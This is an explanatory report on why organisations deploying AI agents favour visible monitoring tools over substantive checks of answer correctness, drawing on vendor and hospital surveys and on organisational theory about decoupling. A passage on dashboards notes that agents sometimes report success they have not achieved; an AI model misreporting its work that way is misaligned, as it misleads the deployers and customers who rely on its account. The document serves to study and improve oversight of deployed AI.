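# Why organisations adopt visible AI safety tools and neglect substantive verification

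## Visible safety tools, substantive checks and the gap between them

Companies, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to answer customers, search records, write code and carry out tasks in other software. An organisation that uses such a system in its own work or products is a *deployer*. The underlying model usually comes from a *developer* such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the deployer adds its own instructions, documents and connections to internal systems. Many of the resulting systems are *agents*, programs in which a language model decides step by step what to do next and calls on other software to do it. Because the developer does not know the deployer's rules or customers, it is largely up to the deployer to find out whether the agent gets things right in that workplace.

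The growing market for AI safety software and services includes tools that record what a system does, tools that block certain outputs, and tools that help people judge whether the outputs are correct. Surveys suggest that organisations using AI adopt the recording tools more readily than those that help check correctness. An organisation can have a dashboard, a written policy and an AI committee before anyone has checked a batch of answers. Outsiders, and often the organisation's own managers, may then take the dashboard and the committee as signs that the system works.

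A hypothetical insurer runs an AI agent that receives 100,000 coverage questions a month, such as whether a policy pays for a burst pipe or covers a borrowed car. The insurer's dashboard shows that the agent completed 99.9% of requests, so about 100 customers got an error message and 99,900 got an answer. Nobody at the insurer knows how many of those answers were wrong. If 1% were, 999 customers a month got false information about their cover, and if 10% were, 9,990 did, but the dashboard would show 99.9% in both cases.

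### What a deployer can buy or build

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces and dashboards | Timings, errors, usage, the sequence of steps | Charts, alerts, a searchable record | Is it running? |
| Guardrails | One prompt, proposed action or draft answer | Pass or block | Does this item break a rule set in advance? |
| Offline tests | Prepared cases and a standard for a good answer | A pass rate before release | Is it right on these cases? |
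| Online scoring | Answers from live use | A score for each answer, and a trend | Is it right, as far as the scorer can tell? |
| Human review | A sample of answers and an expert's time | Verdicts with reasons | Is it right, in the expert's judgement? |
| Outside audit | Documents and records, sometimes access to the system | An opinion or certificate | Either question, or only "did staff follow the procedure?" |

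*Monitoring* means collecting information about a system while it runs, such as logs, errors, cost and alerts. Vendors often call it observability. The practice is much older than today's AI agents. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on how the company's engineers watch large services, recommends four signals: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the system is to full capacity. A dashboard displays the measures that matter most to its users, and an alert notifies a person when something needs attention.

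Agents need one more kind of record, because a single answer may involve a dozen steps. A *trace* lists those steps in order, with a timed entry, called a *span*, for each model call or use of a tool. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes how engineers can use spans to connect a wrong answer to the decision or call that produced it. This helps them repair the fault, but only if somebody already knows that the answer was wrong.

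The dashboard cannot supply that knowledge because software that counts successes usually counts responses with the status code 200, which a web service returns when it handles a request without a technical fault. Google classes a 200 response with the wrong content as an error, and notes that only end-to-end tests can detect it. Steinder and Franke (2026) apply the point to agents in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, writing that "HTTP 200 is not correctness evidence". They add that a fault can surface long after its cause, as when an outdated record that the agent retrieves at step 3 spoils its work at step 18, and that agents sometimes report success they have not achieved. An agent's own account of a finished task is therefore weak evidence too.

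The same division appears in the technical standard for these records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, a shared vocabulary for AI monitoring data, requires the detailed record of a model call to name the operation and, if the call failed, the type of error. It recommends adding the amount of text processed and the reason the model stopped. The question and answer are optional, with a warning that they are likely to contain personal data. A verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect" belongs in a separate kind of event, which somebody has to generate by running an evaluation. The insurer could therefore comply fully with the standard without keeping a copy of what its agent told anyone.

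A *guardrail* is a filter or rule that blocks or limits some of a system's inputs, outputs or actions. Steinder and Franke give the examples of blocking forbidden tool calls, personal data in answers, endless loops and actions outside the agent's remit. Older security software could enforce such rules exactly because it dealt with structured commands. Guardrails for agents have to interpret ordinary language, and current ones often use another language model to do it, so they sometimes make mistakes. At the insurer, a guardrail might stop the agent from disclosing another customer's address. It would let through a polite, fluent but false statement about flood damage unless the insurer had built it to compare each answer with the policy wording, in which case it would also be doing evaluation.

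*Evaluation* means judging a system's outputs or actions against a standard of correctness or safety. Deployers can evaluate a system offline before release or online with live traffic. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, each task in an offline test has defined inputs and criteria for success. The agent usually attempts the task several times because its behaviour varies, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader can be ordinary code, another model or a person. Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

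The insurer could start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, which Anthropic considers a good start. Anthropic considers a task well made if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. The insurer could also run each task several times, because an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The 42% figure is the relevant one if customers expect a consistent answer to the same question.

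Offline tests can also mislead. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found that the grader was rejecting answers such as 96.12 where it expected 96.124991, and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce. The model scored 95% after the test was repaired and the program around the model was made less restrictive. A score that is too high is probably worse for a deployer than one that is too low. As Anthropic also points out, a high score on questions unlike those that customers ask creates false confidence.

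Online scoring deals with that second problem by taking its cases from live use, but live questions come without reference answers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, list the lack of reliable reference answers among the main barriers to checking deployed systems. They report that such answers are often late, expensive or never available. Many deployers therefore use a second language model as a judge. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by a company that sells agent software, describes organisations using model judges for breadth and human reviewers for depth. The judge also needs checking against experts, because if the insurer's judge misreads an exclusion clause in the same way as the agent, it will give the agent's wrong answer a high score.

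Human review is slow and expensive, but even a small sample can give a useful estimate of the error rate. Suppose claims specialists at the insurer read 400 answers picked at random, 0.4% of a month's traffic, and find 20 wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is then 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.3% to 7.6%, or about 3,300 to 7,600 wrong answers a month. That range is wide, but it is enough to decide whether the agent should keep answering unsupervised.

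An outside auditor may issue a certificate after putting new questions to the agent and marking its replies, or after confirming that the insurer has a monitoring policy, a named committee and twelve months of logs. The first audit evaluates the agent, while the second checks whether staff followed a procedure. Internal checks can also be hard to trust. Rao and colleagues report that a participant in one of the NIST workshops asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common.

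A product's label does not show which of these activities a deployer is doing. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of the tools, describes DeepEval as mainly for evaluation and LangSmith as combining tracing, evaluation and the management of test data. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) treats LangSmith as essentially a performance-monitoring system adapted to language models. Both descriptions can be fair, since a buyer may use the tracing and leave the evaluation features unused until someone defines what a right answer is. The word "monitoring" is also ambiguous. Rao and colleagues use it for any measurement after release, including evaluation, but they distinguish "functionality" monitoring, which checks whether the system works as intended, from "operational" monitoring, which checks whether the service stays up.

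### What makes a check substantive

*Substantive verification* is a check that meets two conditions: its result would probably differ if the system were unsafe, and that result can change what the organisation deploys. The completion rate fails the first condition for the danger that worries the insurer's customers, because it would be 99.9% whether the agent was careful or reckless. It meets both conditions for a different danger, that the service collapses on the night of a storm, because the rate would fall and engineers would act on it. So a check is substantive with respect to a particular failure, and someone who says "we monitor the system" hasn't said which failure they mean.

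Whether a check is visible does not determine whether it is substantive. If the insurer scores a random sample of answers every day, shows the error rate on the same dashboard, and blocks any new version of the agent that pushes the rate above 2%, its monitoring is both substantive and visible to anyone in the building. If it instead commissions a careful evaluation, learns that 6% of answers are wrong, files the document and changes nothing, the evaluation meets the first condition but fails the second. However good its method, it is symbolic as a control on what reaches customers. Another insurer might have no proper dashboard but employ a specialist who reads fifty conversations every Friday and has the authority to switch the agent off. That check would be substantive, even though an outsider would see very little of it.

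Visible safety tools do not fundamentally compete with substantive ones, since a logging system supplies the transcripts that a grader needs. Problems arise when an organisation collects logs but does not grade them.

### Two kinds of decoupling

Long before AI agents existed, scholars of organisations used the term *decoupling* for a lasting gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does or achieves. A deployer that installed tracing in March and plans to have tests by May is not an example, because the gap is meant to be temporary.

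Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that researchers had concentrated on one form of the gap and overlooked a more common and more consequential one. The familiar form is *policy-practice decoupling*, in which people do not carry out a policy. For example, a school requires every pupil to read for twenty minutes each evening and a parent to sign a log, but the parents sign all seven boxes on Sunday night and nobody has read anything. The overlooked form is *means-ends decoupling*, in which people carry out the policy faithfully but it does little for its stated goal. In the same school, this would mean that the children do read every evening but read no better at the end of the year because the books are far too easy.

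Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, found that knowing an organisation has adopted a practice reveals little on its own. They interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen non-profit organisations around San Francisco. Of these organisations, 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first, but the plans and how people used them varied enormously. The paper also draws on Michael Power's work on auditing. Organisations really do carry out audits, and they set up committees and officers to handle them, but those units can be remote from the organisation's main work and have little effect on it.

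The insurer would show policy-practice decoupling if its AI policy promised that specialists would review 200 answers a month, but no one had done so since the launch. It would show means-ends decoupling if staff followed the monitoring policy exactly, watching the dashboard daily and repairing every outage within the hour, but the share of wrong answers did not change. Means-ends decoupling is harder to notice because an inspector who asks whether staff do what the policy requires will correctly hear that they do. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) likewise argues that researchers on corporate responsibility should move on from whether companies carry out their programmes to what those programmes do for society and the environment.

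### Safety work and the safety of work

Safety science makes a similar distinction in the study of workplace injury. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, define *safety work* as the activities in an organisation whose primary purpose is to manage safety, such as meetings, risk assessments and inspections. The *safety of work* is the prevention of injury itself, which safety work may or may not achieve.

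They also argue that prevented injuries are extremely hard to measure or demonstrate, so evidence of safety work takes the place of evidence that work is safe. They consider safety work primarily a performance, though it may also help prevent harm. They do not conclude that organisations should give it up, because an organisation that did no safety work could not persuade its stakeholders that it was doing enough, and so could not pursue its main business.

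The scheme sorts safety work into four kinds, which the hostile blog post *smoke screen safety* lists in order to reject. Social safety work affirms that the organisation values safety. Demonstrated safety work proves it to outsiders. Administrative safety work sets rules and follows them, and physical safety work changes the working environment. The blogger objects that safety consists in helping people to tackle risk, not in any of these things. The list has some support, though, as a description of how safety staff spend their time. In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that the professionals they studied concentrated on the first three kinds, found physical safety work hard to pursue inside their organisations, and often could not state an objective for their own tasks. The insurer's AI committee, its assurance pack for corporate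 clients and its review policy would fall under those three kinds. Preventing the agent from confirming cover without a human signature would be closest to physical safety work.

The parallel with injuries is imperfect in one respect, because the insurer has less excuse than a safety manager for not measuring outcomes. Serious accidents at a given site are rare, so a year without one proves little, and a safety manager has some excuse for counting inspections instead. The insurer's agent produces 100,000 answers a month, and if the insurer keeps the text, a specialist can check any of them against the policy wording.

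## What surveys show about how organisations monitor and test the AI they deploy

Most of the figures on how deployers check their AI agents come from companies that sell AI tools or report on the industry. These figures support the view that monitoring is more common than evaluation, but the gap within a single survey can be 37 percentage points, 19 points or negative, depending on which two numbers are compared. In a larger, better-designed survey with federal funding, US hospitals report checking the accuracy of their predictive models more thoroughly than they follow up on them after launch.

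### LangChain's survey of agent builders

LangChain collected 1,340 responses to a public survey between 18 November and 2 December 2025. Some form of observability for their agents was in place for 89% of respondents, and 62% had detailed tracing. Evaluation was less common, with 52.4% running offline tests and 37.3% running online evaluations. LangChain's headline compares the 89% with the 52%, a gap of 37 points.

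That comparison sets all kinds of monitoring against only one kind of evaluation. Since 29.5% of respondents said they did no evaluation, about 70% did some, and the like-for-like gap is closer to 19 points. Comparing other figures from the same survey produces quite different results.

| Respondents | Monitoring | Evaluation | Monitoring minus evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Any observability, 89% | Offline tests, 52.4% | 37 points |
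| All | Any observability, 89% | Any evaluation, 70.5% | 19 points |
| All | Detailed tracing, 62% | Any evaluation, 70.5% | −9 points |
| With agents in production | Any observability, 94% | Any evaluation, 77.2% | 17 points |
| With agents in production | Any observability, 94% | Online evaluation, 44.8% | 49 points |

If only detailed tracing counts as monitoring, evaluation is more common than monitoring. "Any observability" and "any evaluation" are both easy standards to meet. A chart of server errors would probably satisfy the first, and running a handful of test questions once would probably satisfy the second.

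More than nine in ten respondents with an AI agent in production monitor it in some way, but fewer than half evaluate what it does in live use. This gap doesn't seem to come from indifference to quality, because about a third of all respondents named quality as the main obstacle to putting agents into production, the most common answer.

LangChain sells software for both monitoring and evaluation, and the survey page ends by inviting readers to get started with it. The company gains if readers believe that everyone already has observability and should buy evaluation next. This is a reason to be cautious about the headline, though it doesn't make the underlying answers false.

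The sample is a bigger problem. Of the respondents, 63% worked at technology companies and 49% worked in organisations with fewer than 100 people. Many said they build their own agents with LangChain's software. The results also describe "organizations" although individuals answered, so one company could have been counted several times.

The choice of respondents greatly affects survey results, even on the basic question of whether organisations use agents at all. In LangChain's survey, 57.3% of respondents had agents in production. In a McKinsey survey that excluded off-the-shelf tools, cited in the blog post *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025), fewer than 10% had got beyond the pilot stage. LangChain's respondents were evidently unusually far along with agents, and they probably both monitor and evaluate them more than the average deployer does. It is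 hard to say whether this makes the gap between monitoring and evaluation look larger or smaller.

### VentureBeat's monthly surveys

In June 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 157 respondents from organisations with at least 100 employees about what their organisations monitor once an AI agent is live. According to VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap*, 51% of the organisations monitored only whether the agent was functioning, while 23% monitored whether its answers were right. The rest reviewed answers ad hoc or did not know.

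A firm that scores its agent's answers presumably also monitors whether the agent is running. On that assumption, about 74% in VentureBeat's survey had some kind of automated monitoring and 23% had automated checks on correctness, a gap of 51 points. The gap in LangChain's figures for live systems is similar, at 49 points, even though the two surveys recruited different people and worded their questions differently. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain VentureBeat's gap, since in a random sample of 157 the margin of error would be about 8 points on the 74% and 7 on the 23%.

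Only 8% of the organisations surveyed ran no evaluations before release, although 17% had no dedicated tool for evaluating agents. VentureBeat concludes that evaluations failing to match reality are a bigger problem than firms not running them. The share of all organisations that run no evaluations is probably higher than 8%, because the respondents chose to take part in a survey about evaluation. VentureBeat itself advises treating the sample as organisations that are actively setting up evaluation practices.

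In the previous year, half of the organisations had released an agent or AI feature that passed internal evaluation and then failed in front of a customer. A quarter had seen this more than once. Another 36% reported no such failure, and 6% did not track causes closely enough to know. The remaining 8% did no pre-release evaluation. Excluding them, the share that had such a failure rises to about 54%.

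A firm with quite good tests could easily be among the half that reported a failure, so the figure does not prove that the evaluations are worthless. Suppose a firm's tests catch 95% of faulty versions, and its engineers produce ten faulty versions in a year. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A firm that releases more often has more chances to let one through. VentureBeat does not say how many faults testing stopped, and its definition of a failure covers anything from one incorrect output to a broken workflow. The figure does show that passing an internal evaluation is weak evidence of safety unless one knows how hard the evaluation was to pass.

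#### Trust in evaluation

In June only 5% of respondents fully trusted automated evaluation, and the most common complaint, from 29%, was that its results match real-world outcomes poorly. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a consultancy's summary of VentureBeat's July survey of 108 firms, reports that trust rose to 13% and that this complaint fell to 19%. The share reporting a failure after a passed evaluation barely changed, from 50% to 49%.

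About 8 of 157 firms trusted their tests in the first month, and about 14 of 108 did in the second. These counts are small, and the respondents differed between the two months. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* attributes the increase mainly to firms that had not yet had a customer-facing failure. Firms that had experienced one trusted their tests much less. Confidence may therefore have grown because nothing had gone wrong yet, which is weak evidence that the tests work when a deployment is new.

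VentureBeat also found that firms with such failures were moving faster towards letting agents act without human approval, and it interprets this as an effect of the failures. A simpler explanation is that firms that release many agents have more opportunities to fail and more reason to automate their releases, so the two would occur together even if neither caused the other.

Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported a reversal in VentureBeat's August survey of 140 respondents. Among organisations with autonomous agents, 56% either let automated evaluation alone approve some changes to live systems or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. Among organisations that run pre-release evaluations, 61% reported customer-facing failures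 after a passed evaluation, compared with 54% in June on the same basis. Samples of this size could produce this difference by chance.

Another August result suggests that these samples are unstable. Use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. A change in who answered is at least as plausible an explanation as Plumb's, which is a substantial increase in adoption, because it seems unlikely that more than a quarter of these companies took up the same product in four weeks. Plumb reports that final purchasing decision-makers made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. VentureBeat's monthly changes are probably best ignored unless they are large and last for several months.

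#### Planned spending

VentureBeat also asked which single investment in reliability or evaluation would grow most over the next year. In June, respondents most often chose production observability, ahead of human review at 26% and automated evaluation at 16%.

| Area expected to grow most | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review workflows | 31% | 30% |
| Production observability | 30% | 26% |
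| Automated evaluation | 19% | 21% |
| Safety and policy evaluation | 16% | 11% |

If human review counts as a form of evaluation, 62% of the August respondents expected their largest increase to be in evaluation and 26% in observability. This is some evidence against the view that the money always goes to dashboards, but it doesn't refute it, because the question was about growth in spending, not amounts. A firm that already spends heavily on observability might well expect its largest increase elsewhere. "Human review workflows" is also a loose category. It could mean a specialist who compares answers with policy documents, or a manager who approves dozens of answers in quick succession.

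Dissatisfaction with the tools might be another reason for new spending, but survey results differ on how dissatisfied users are. In *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), a survey by Cleanlab, which sells AI reliability software, teams rated observability and evaluation lowest among the parts of their agent technology, and fewer than one team in three was satisfied with them. VentureBeat's June respondents gave their evaluation tools a moderately good average of 3.8 out of 5.

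### Teams that rely on people

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) gathered evidence more directly from engineers. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and ran a survey that drew 306 responses, and they analysed the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Most of the researchers work at universities, though some work at IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and several technology companies supported the work with gifts.

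Pan and colleagues found that 15 of the 20 teams they interviewed (75%) did without formal benchmarks, meaning curated sets of tasks with expected outputs. Those 15 teams still evaluated their agents by comparing two versions on real users, collecting users' feedback or relying on production monitoring. The other five built their own benchmarks, one from scratch with answers labelled by experts and four from existing material such as support tickets and logs.

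Some of these substitutes are better than others. The insurer would quickly learn from customer feedback if its agent were rude or slow. But a customer who is wrongly told that the policy covers flood damage will probably be pleased with the answer, and will complain only after a flood. Pan and colleagues describe a similar problem with an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers. The team learns of errors only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients.

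The other result is that 74% rely on human evaluation, in which experts, operators or users check the outputs. Only 31 respondents answered this question, so 74% is about 23 people, and a random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 86%. Human evaluation was the most common method, but the answers don't establish that each team depends "primarily" on it, as the paper's summary states. Respondents could tick several methods, and 52% ticked model judges and 42% rule-based checks.

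The interviews are more informative than the percentages because they describe what people do. In one case, the agent proposes a repair to a computer system and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. Two other teams have a model judge rate its confidence in each answer. They send experts the doubtful answers and a random sample of the confident ones, which can catch mistakes the judge was confident about. All the interviewed teams that used model judges combined them with some form of human review.

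Most of the surveyed agents also have little room to go wrong unobserved, because 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Checks like the engineer's decision can be substantive without an evaluation product, if the engineer sometimes refuses. The study has no figures on how often people refuse or how often those refusals are correct.

Pan and colleagues also do not report how many teams have dashboards or traces, so their data cannot be used to measure the gap between monitoring and evaluation. Many of their respondents came from their own professional networks, and they ask readers to treat the findings as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study is most useful as a correction to the vendor surveys, because a team may look weak on evaluation in a questionnaire about test sets and scoring software even when an expert on that team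 approves every action the agent takes.

### The counter-case of US hospitals

The best survey data on AI deployment come from hospitals, where most of the systems are not agents. Hospitals use *predictive AI*, models that calculate a risk or classify a patient, for example by estimating who is likely to develop sepsis or miss an appointment. The American Hospital Association's survey of every US hospital includes a section on information technology, which a federal health office funds. The 2024 round ran from April to September, and 2,253 non-federal acute care hospitals replied, a response rate of 51%. The analysts weighted the answers to correct for lower response rates among some kinds of hospital.

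Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI models. They then examined the share of models that each of these hospitals had checked on its own data.

| Check in 2024 | All or most models | Some or few | Don't know | None (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% | about 3% |
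| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% | about 5% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% | about 3% |

The pattern among hospitals was the reverse of that among agent builders. Of the hospitals, 71% had checked the accuracy of all or most of their models, 13 points more than had followed them up after launch. Accuracy testing was also slightly more common than having a committee or task force for predictive AI, which 66% had.

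The questionnaire's wording weakens this contrast. Its third item, "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", combines two activities that the surveys of agents separate. A hospital that compares a sepsis model's warnings with what happened to the patients is evaluating the model, no matter when it does so. The survey also had no questions about logs, uptime or error alerts, which hospitals may well have for nearly every system they run. The hospital figures therefore show that evaluation can become normal practice across a large sector, but not that hospitals evaluate more than they monitor in the ordinary technical sense.

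Hospitals using these models also tested them more thoroughly in 2024 than in 2023. The share that had tested all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The share that had tested at least one hardly changed, from 80% to 82% for accuracy and from 73% to 74% for bias. Hospitals that already tested some of their models apparently began testing more of them.

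Nong and colleagues' 2025 analysis of the 2023 survey gave lower figures, 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. Those figures fit the federal brief's "all or most" category, while the 80% and 73% also count hospitals that had tested only some or few of their models. The analysis and the brief still differ by two points on accuracy, probably because they handled weights and missing answers slightly differently.

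The national averages conceal a wide spread, as Chang and colleagues show for 2024.

| Hospital | Tested all or most models for accuracy | Followed up all or most after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 38% |
| Uses the leading supplier of health records software | 80% | 63% |
| Uses another supplier | 52% | 49% |

The share of independent hospitals that had tested most of their models for accuracy was 44% in 2023 and did not rise over the year. Only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems. The counter-case therefore rests mainly on hospitals that belong to a larger organisation, and a model adopted by an independent hospital is less likely to be tested locally.

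The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically its chief information officer. Of these respondents, 15% did not know what share of their hospital's models had been tested for accuracy, about five times as many as said "none". Some of these hospitals surely do test their models, in a clinical department that the information officer rarely hears from. But the results seem unlikely to determine which models a hospital uses if the respondent does not know whether a test took place.

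### The size of the gap

More organisations monitor their AI agents than evaluate them. The gap is roughly 15 to 20 percentage points if any monitoring or evaluation counts, and about 50 points if only systematic evaluation of live agents counts as evaluation. The first estimate comes from LangChain's survey alone. The second, which matters more to a deployer's customers, is supported by both LangChain's and VentureBeat's surveys. Both surveys relied on volunteers with an interest in the subject, so neither estimate can be generalised to all deployers, and the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

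The gap between monitoring and testing shrinks or disappears in several groups. Nearly all of VentureBeat's respondents evaluate before release, and among LangChain's, some form of evaluation is more common than detailed tracing. Large hospital systems test most of their predictive models, and the small teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed often have an expert check the output before anyone acts on it. Organisations mostly fall short in checking an agent's answers after release, when the questions come from real customers and nobody has prepared the right answers in advance.

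All of these figures are self-reported, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. An employee can easily check whether the company has a dashboard, but "evaluation" can mean many different things. If the insurer ran 20 test questions in March and never looked at them again, its manager could truthfully tick the same box as a manager at a rival whose specialists read 400 random answers every month. People also tend to give answers that reflect well on them, which is easier when the term is vague.

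The surveys provide even less evidence on whether a bad result changes anything, the second condition for substantive verification. Neither LangChain nor the federal brief reports how often a failed test stopped or delayed a release. VentureBeat's question about automated approval came closest. In August, 27% of its respondents already let some low-risk agents put changes into live systems based on automated evaluation alone. At those firms the evaluation determines what gets deployed, but in June only 5% of respondents fully trusted such evaluations.

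Better evidence would have to come from records, rather than people's recollections, of test results, release dates, and what the organisation did when a test result conflicted with a planned release. Studies of public documents, such as the AI Agent Index, are limited to what companies choose to disclose. Pan and colleagues say they are pursuing direct audits of deployed systems as a follow-up to their interviews. An auditor with that access could pick ten failed tests and check how many of the failing versions reached customers.

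## How the need to look responsible separates formal policy from daily practice

Many deployers monitor their AI agents without evaluating what the agents tell customers. Sociologists have argued since the 1970s that such gaps arise because organisations depend on outsiders who cannot see their work, and so adopt the offices, policies and tools those outsiders expect, whether or not these help with the work. The best evidence for this comes from corporate governance. The evidence from AI is more limited, and much of it fits a less cynical explanation equally well.

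### Meyer and Rowan's argument

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations have so much formal structure if it coordinates so little work. Researchers who looked inside organisations kept finding that people broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and made inspections too vague to matter. These findings conflicted with the view of most theorists that organisations have departments, policies and job titles because these coordinate work efficiently.

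Meyer and Rowan argue that outsiders reward organisations for having formal structures. Laws, professions and public opinion shape ideas of what a well-run organisation contains. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths because people take them for granted without asking how they affect results. An organisation that adopts them gains trust and money and is harder to accuse of negligence. In one of their examples, a company needs a safety department and safety rules, and a No Smoking sign protects it from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces the sign. In another, an economic forecast that no one reads or believes still helps to win over investors, and managers can point to it as proof that they acted prudently if the plan fails.

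Accepted rules are hard to apply in daily work. They are too general to fit every case, rules from different sources contradict one another, and following a rule can cost a lot and achieve little. Suppose the insurer's AI policy promises that a claims specialist will approve every answer involving an exclusion. If 30,000 of the month's 100,000 questions involve one, and each approval takes four minutes, the policy requires 2,000 hours of work a month, or about thirteen full-time specialists, which is the expense the insurer bought the agent to avoid.

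Meyer and Rowan consider several responses to the gap between policy and practice and find a drawback in each. If the insurer drops the promise, it loses the trust the promise brought. If it keeps the promise exactly, customers wait and complain. If it admits that policy and practice differ, it discredits the policy, and if it announces a reform, it concedes that the present arrangement is not good enough.

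So organisations tend to keep the formal structure and let daily work depart from it. Managers delegate to professionals and do not inspect their work closely. Goals become vague, and performance figures disappear from view. Meyer and Rowan wrote that hospitals tried to ignore their cure rates and that schools played down measures of achievement. At the insurer, specialists would look at whichever answers happened to worry them, and the AI committee would record that a review policy was in place.

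Inspection threatens this arrangement because it can expose the gap between policy and practice. In an organisation that depends on outsiders' confidence, Meyer and Rowan argue, close checking "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". Managers therefore keep inspection rare or turn it into a ceremony. This point bears most directly on AI, since a marked sample of answers from the insurer's agent could show that it gives bad advice, while a chart of completed requests could not. Boards, accreditors and government agencies often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because doing so is easier and more stable than inspecting.

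Meyer and Rowan think people in these organisations mostly act in good faith and work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right, so policy and practice can separate without anyone lying. They take no position on whether society is worse off. They also expect the gap between policy and practice to vary. Customers can inspect a car, so a carmaker has to attend to quality, whereas a school's graduates are much harder to discredit. An AI deployer could resemble either, depending on who can check the AI's answers.

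The 1977 article proposes a theory and suggests ways to test it, but one of its examples is now dated. It describes hospitals as avoiding data on their own effectiveness, yet most US hospitals with predictive AI now report testing their models for accuracy. Testing a model is a smaller step than publishing cure rates, but organisations that depend heavily on public confidence evidently can measure whether their tools work.

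### Why organisations copy one another

Meyer and Rowan explain why an organisation adopts accepted structures, but say less about how the same structures spread through a whole industry. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* recounts how Walter Powell, then a young academic, watched students change from colourful clothes into business dress before job interviews. He and Paul DiMaggio wanted to know why organisations also become alike. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argue that the state and the professions have replaced competition as the main cause.

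They describe three pressures. *Coercive* pressure comes from those with power over an organisation, such as a government or a large customer. *Mimetic* pressure comes from uncertainty, when managers who don't know what works copy an organisation that seems to know. *Normative* pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods and take them from job to job. The insurer could face all three in one year. A corporate client asks for an AI policy before renewing its contract, the new head of AI buys the dashboard that a rival uses, and the engineers set up the tracing software they learned in their previous jobs.

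Some safety practices are easier to copy than others. The insurer can see that a rival has an AI committee and can buy the same monitoring product. Copying the rival's test questions would help little, because the right answers depend on each company's policy wording. Imitation would therefore tend to give firms in an industry similar tools and committees, but each firm would still have to work out what a correct answer is. That would produce something like the pattern in the surveys, even if no firm had anything to hide.

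However, similarity does not imply decoupling, because a firm can copy a practice and still carry it out thoroughly. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, Boxenbaum's review of four decades of this research, lists the causal relationships among the field's central ideas as one of the points that still need examination.

### Pay plans and share buybacks that stayed on paper

The strongest evidence that organisations benefit from looking responsible comes from a series of studies by James Westphal and Edward Zajac. In the 1980s and 1990s, large investors complained that the chief executives of American companies did not answer to shareholders. One accepted remedy was the long-term incentive plan, which pays executives only if the company meets performance goals over three to six years. Chief executives had reason to dislike these plans because they made their pay less certain.

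*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) found that many companies announced a plan and then granted little or nothing under it. This was more common in companies with powerful chief executives and in those that had been performing badly. Companies that adopted the plans early were more likely to intend to use them, while later adopters were more likely to be seeking respectability.

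The follow-up study, *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998), used ten years of data on more than 400 corporations to see how investors responded. Share prices rose significantly when a company announced a plan, even if the company did not go on to use it. Adopting a plan symbolically also relieved the pressure for something better, which made other reforms less likely, including ones that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board.

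The share price can rise after an announcement even if investors aren't gullible. Suppose everyone knows that 60% of announced plans are real and that a real plan adds 2% to a company's value. If nobody can tell on the day which plans are real, every announcement should raise the share price by 1.2%, including announcements of empty plans. Westphal and Zajac assume that investors reason sensibly within limits but lack information. A client who reads a supplier's AI policy is in a similar position. If six in ten suppliers with such a policy carry it out, the client can reasonably trust all ten a little more, and the four that don't carry it out benefit too.

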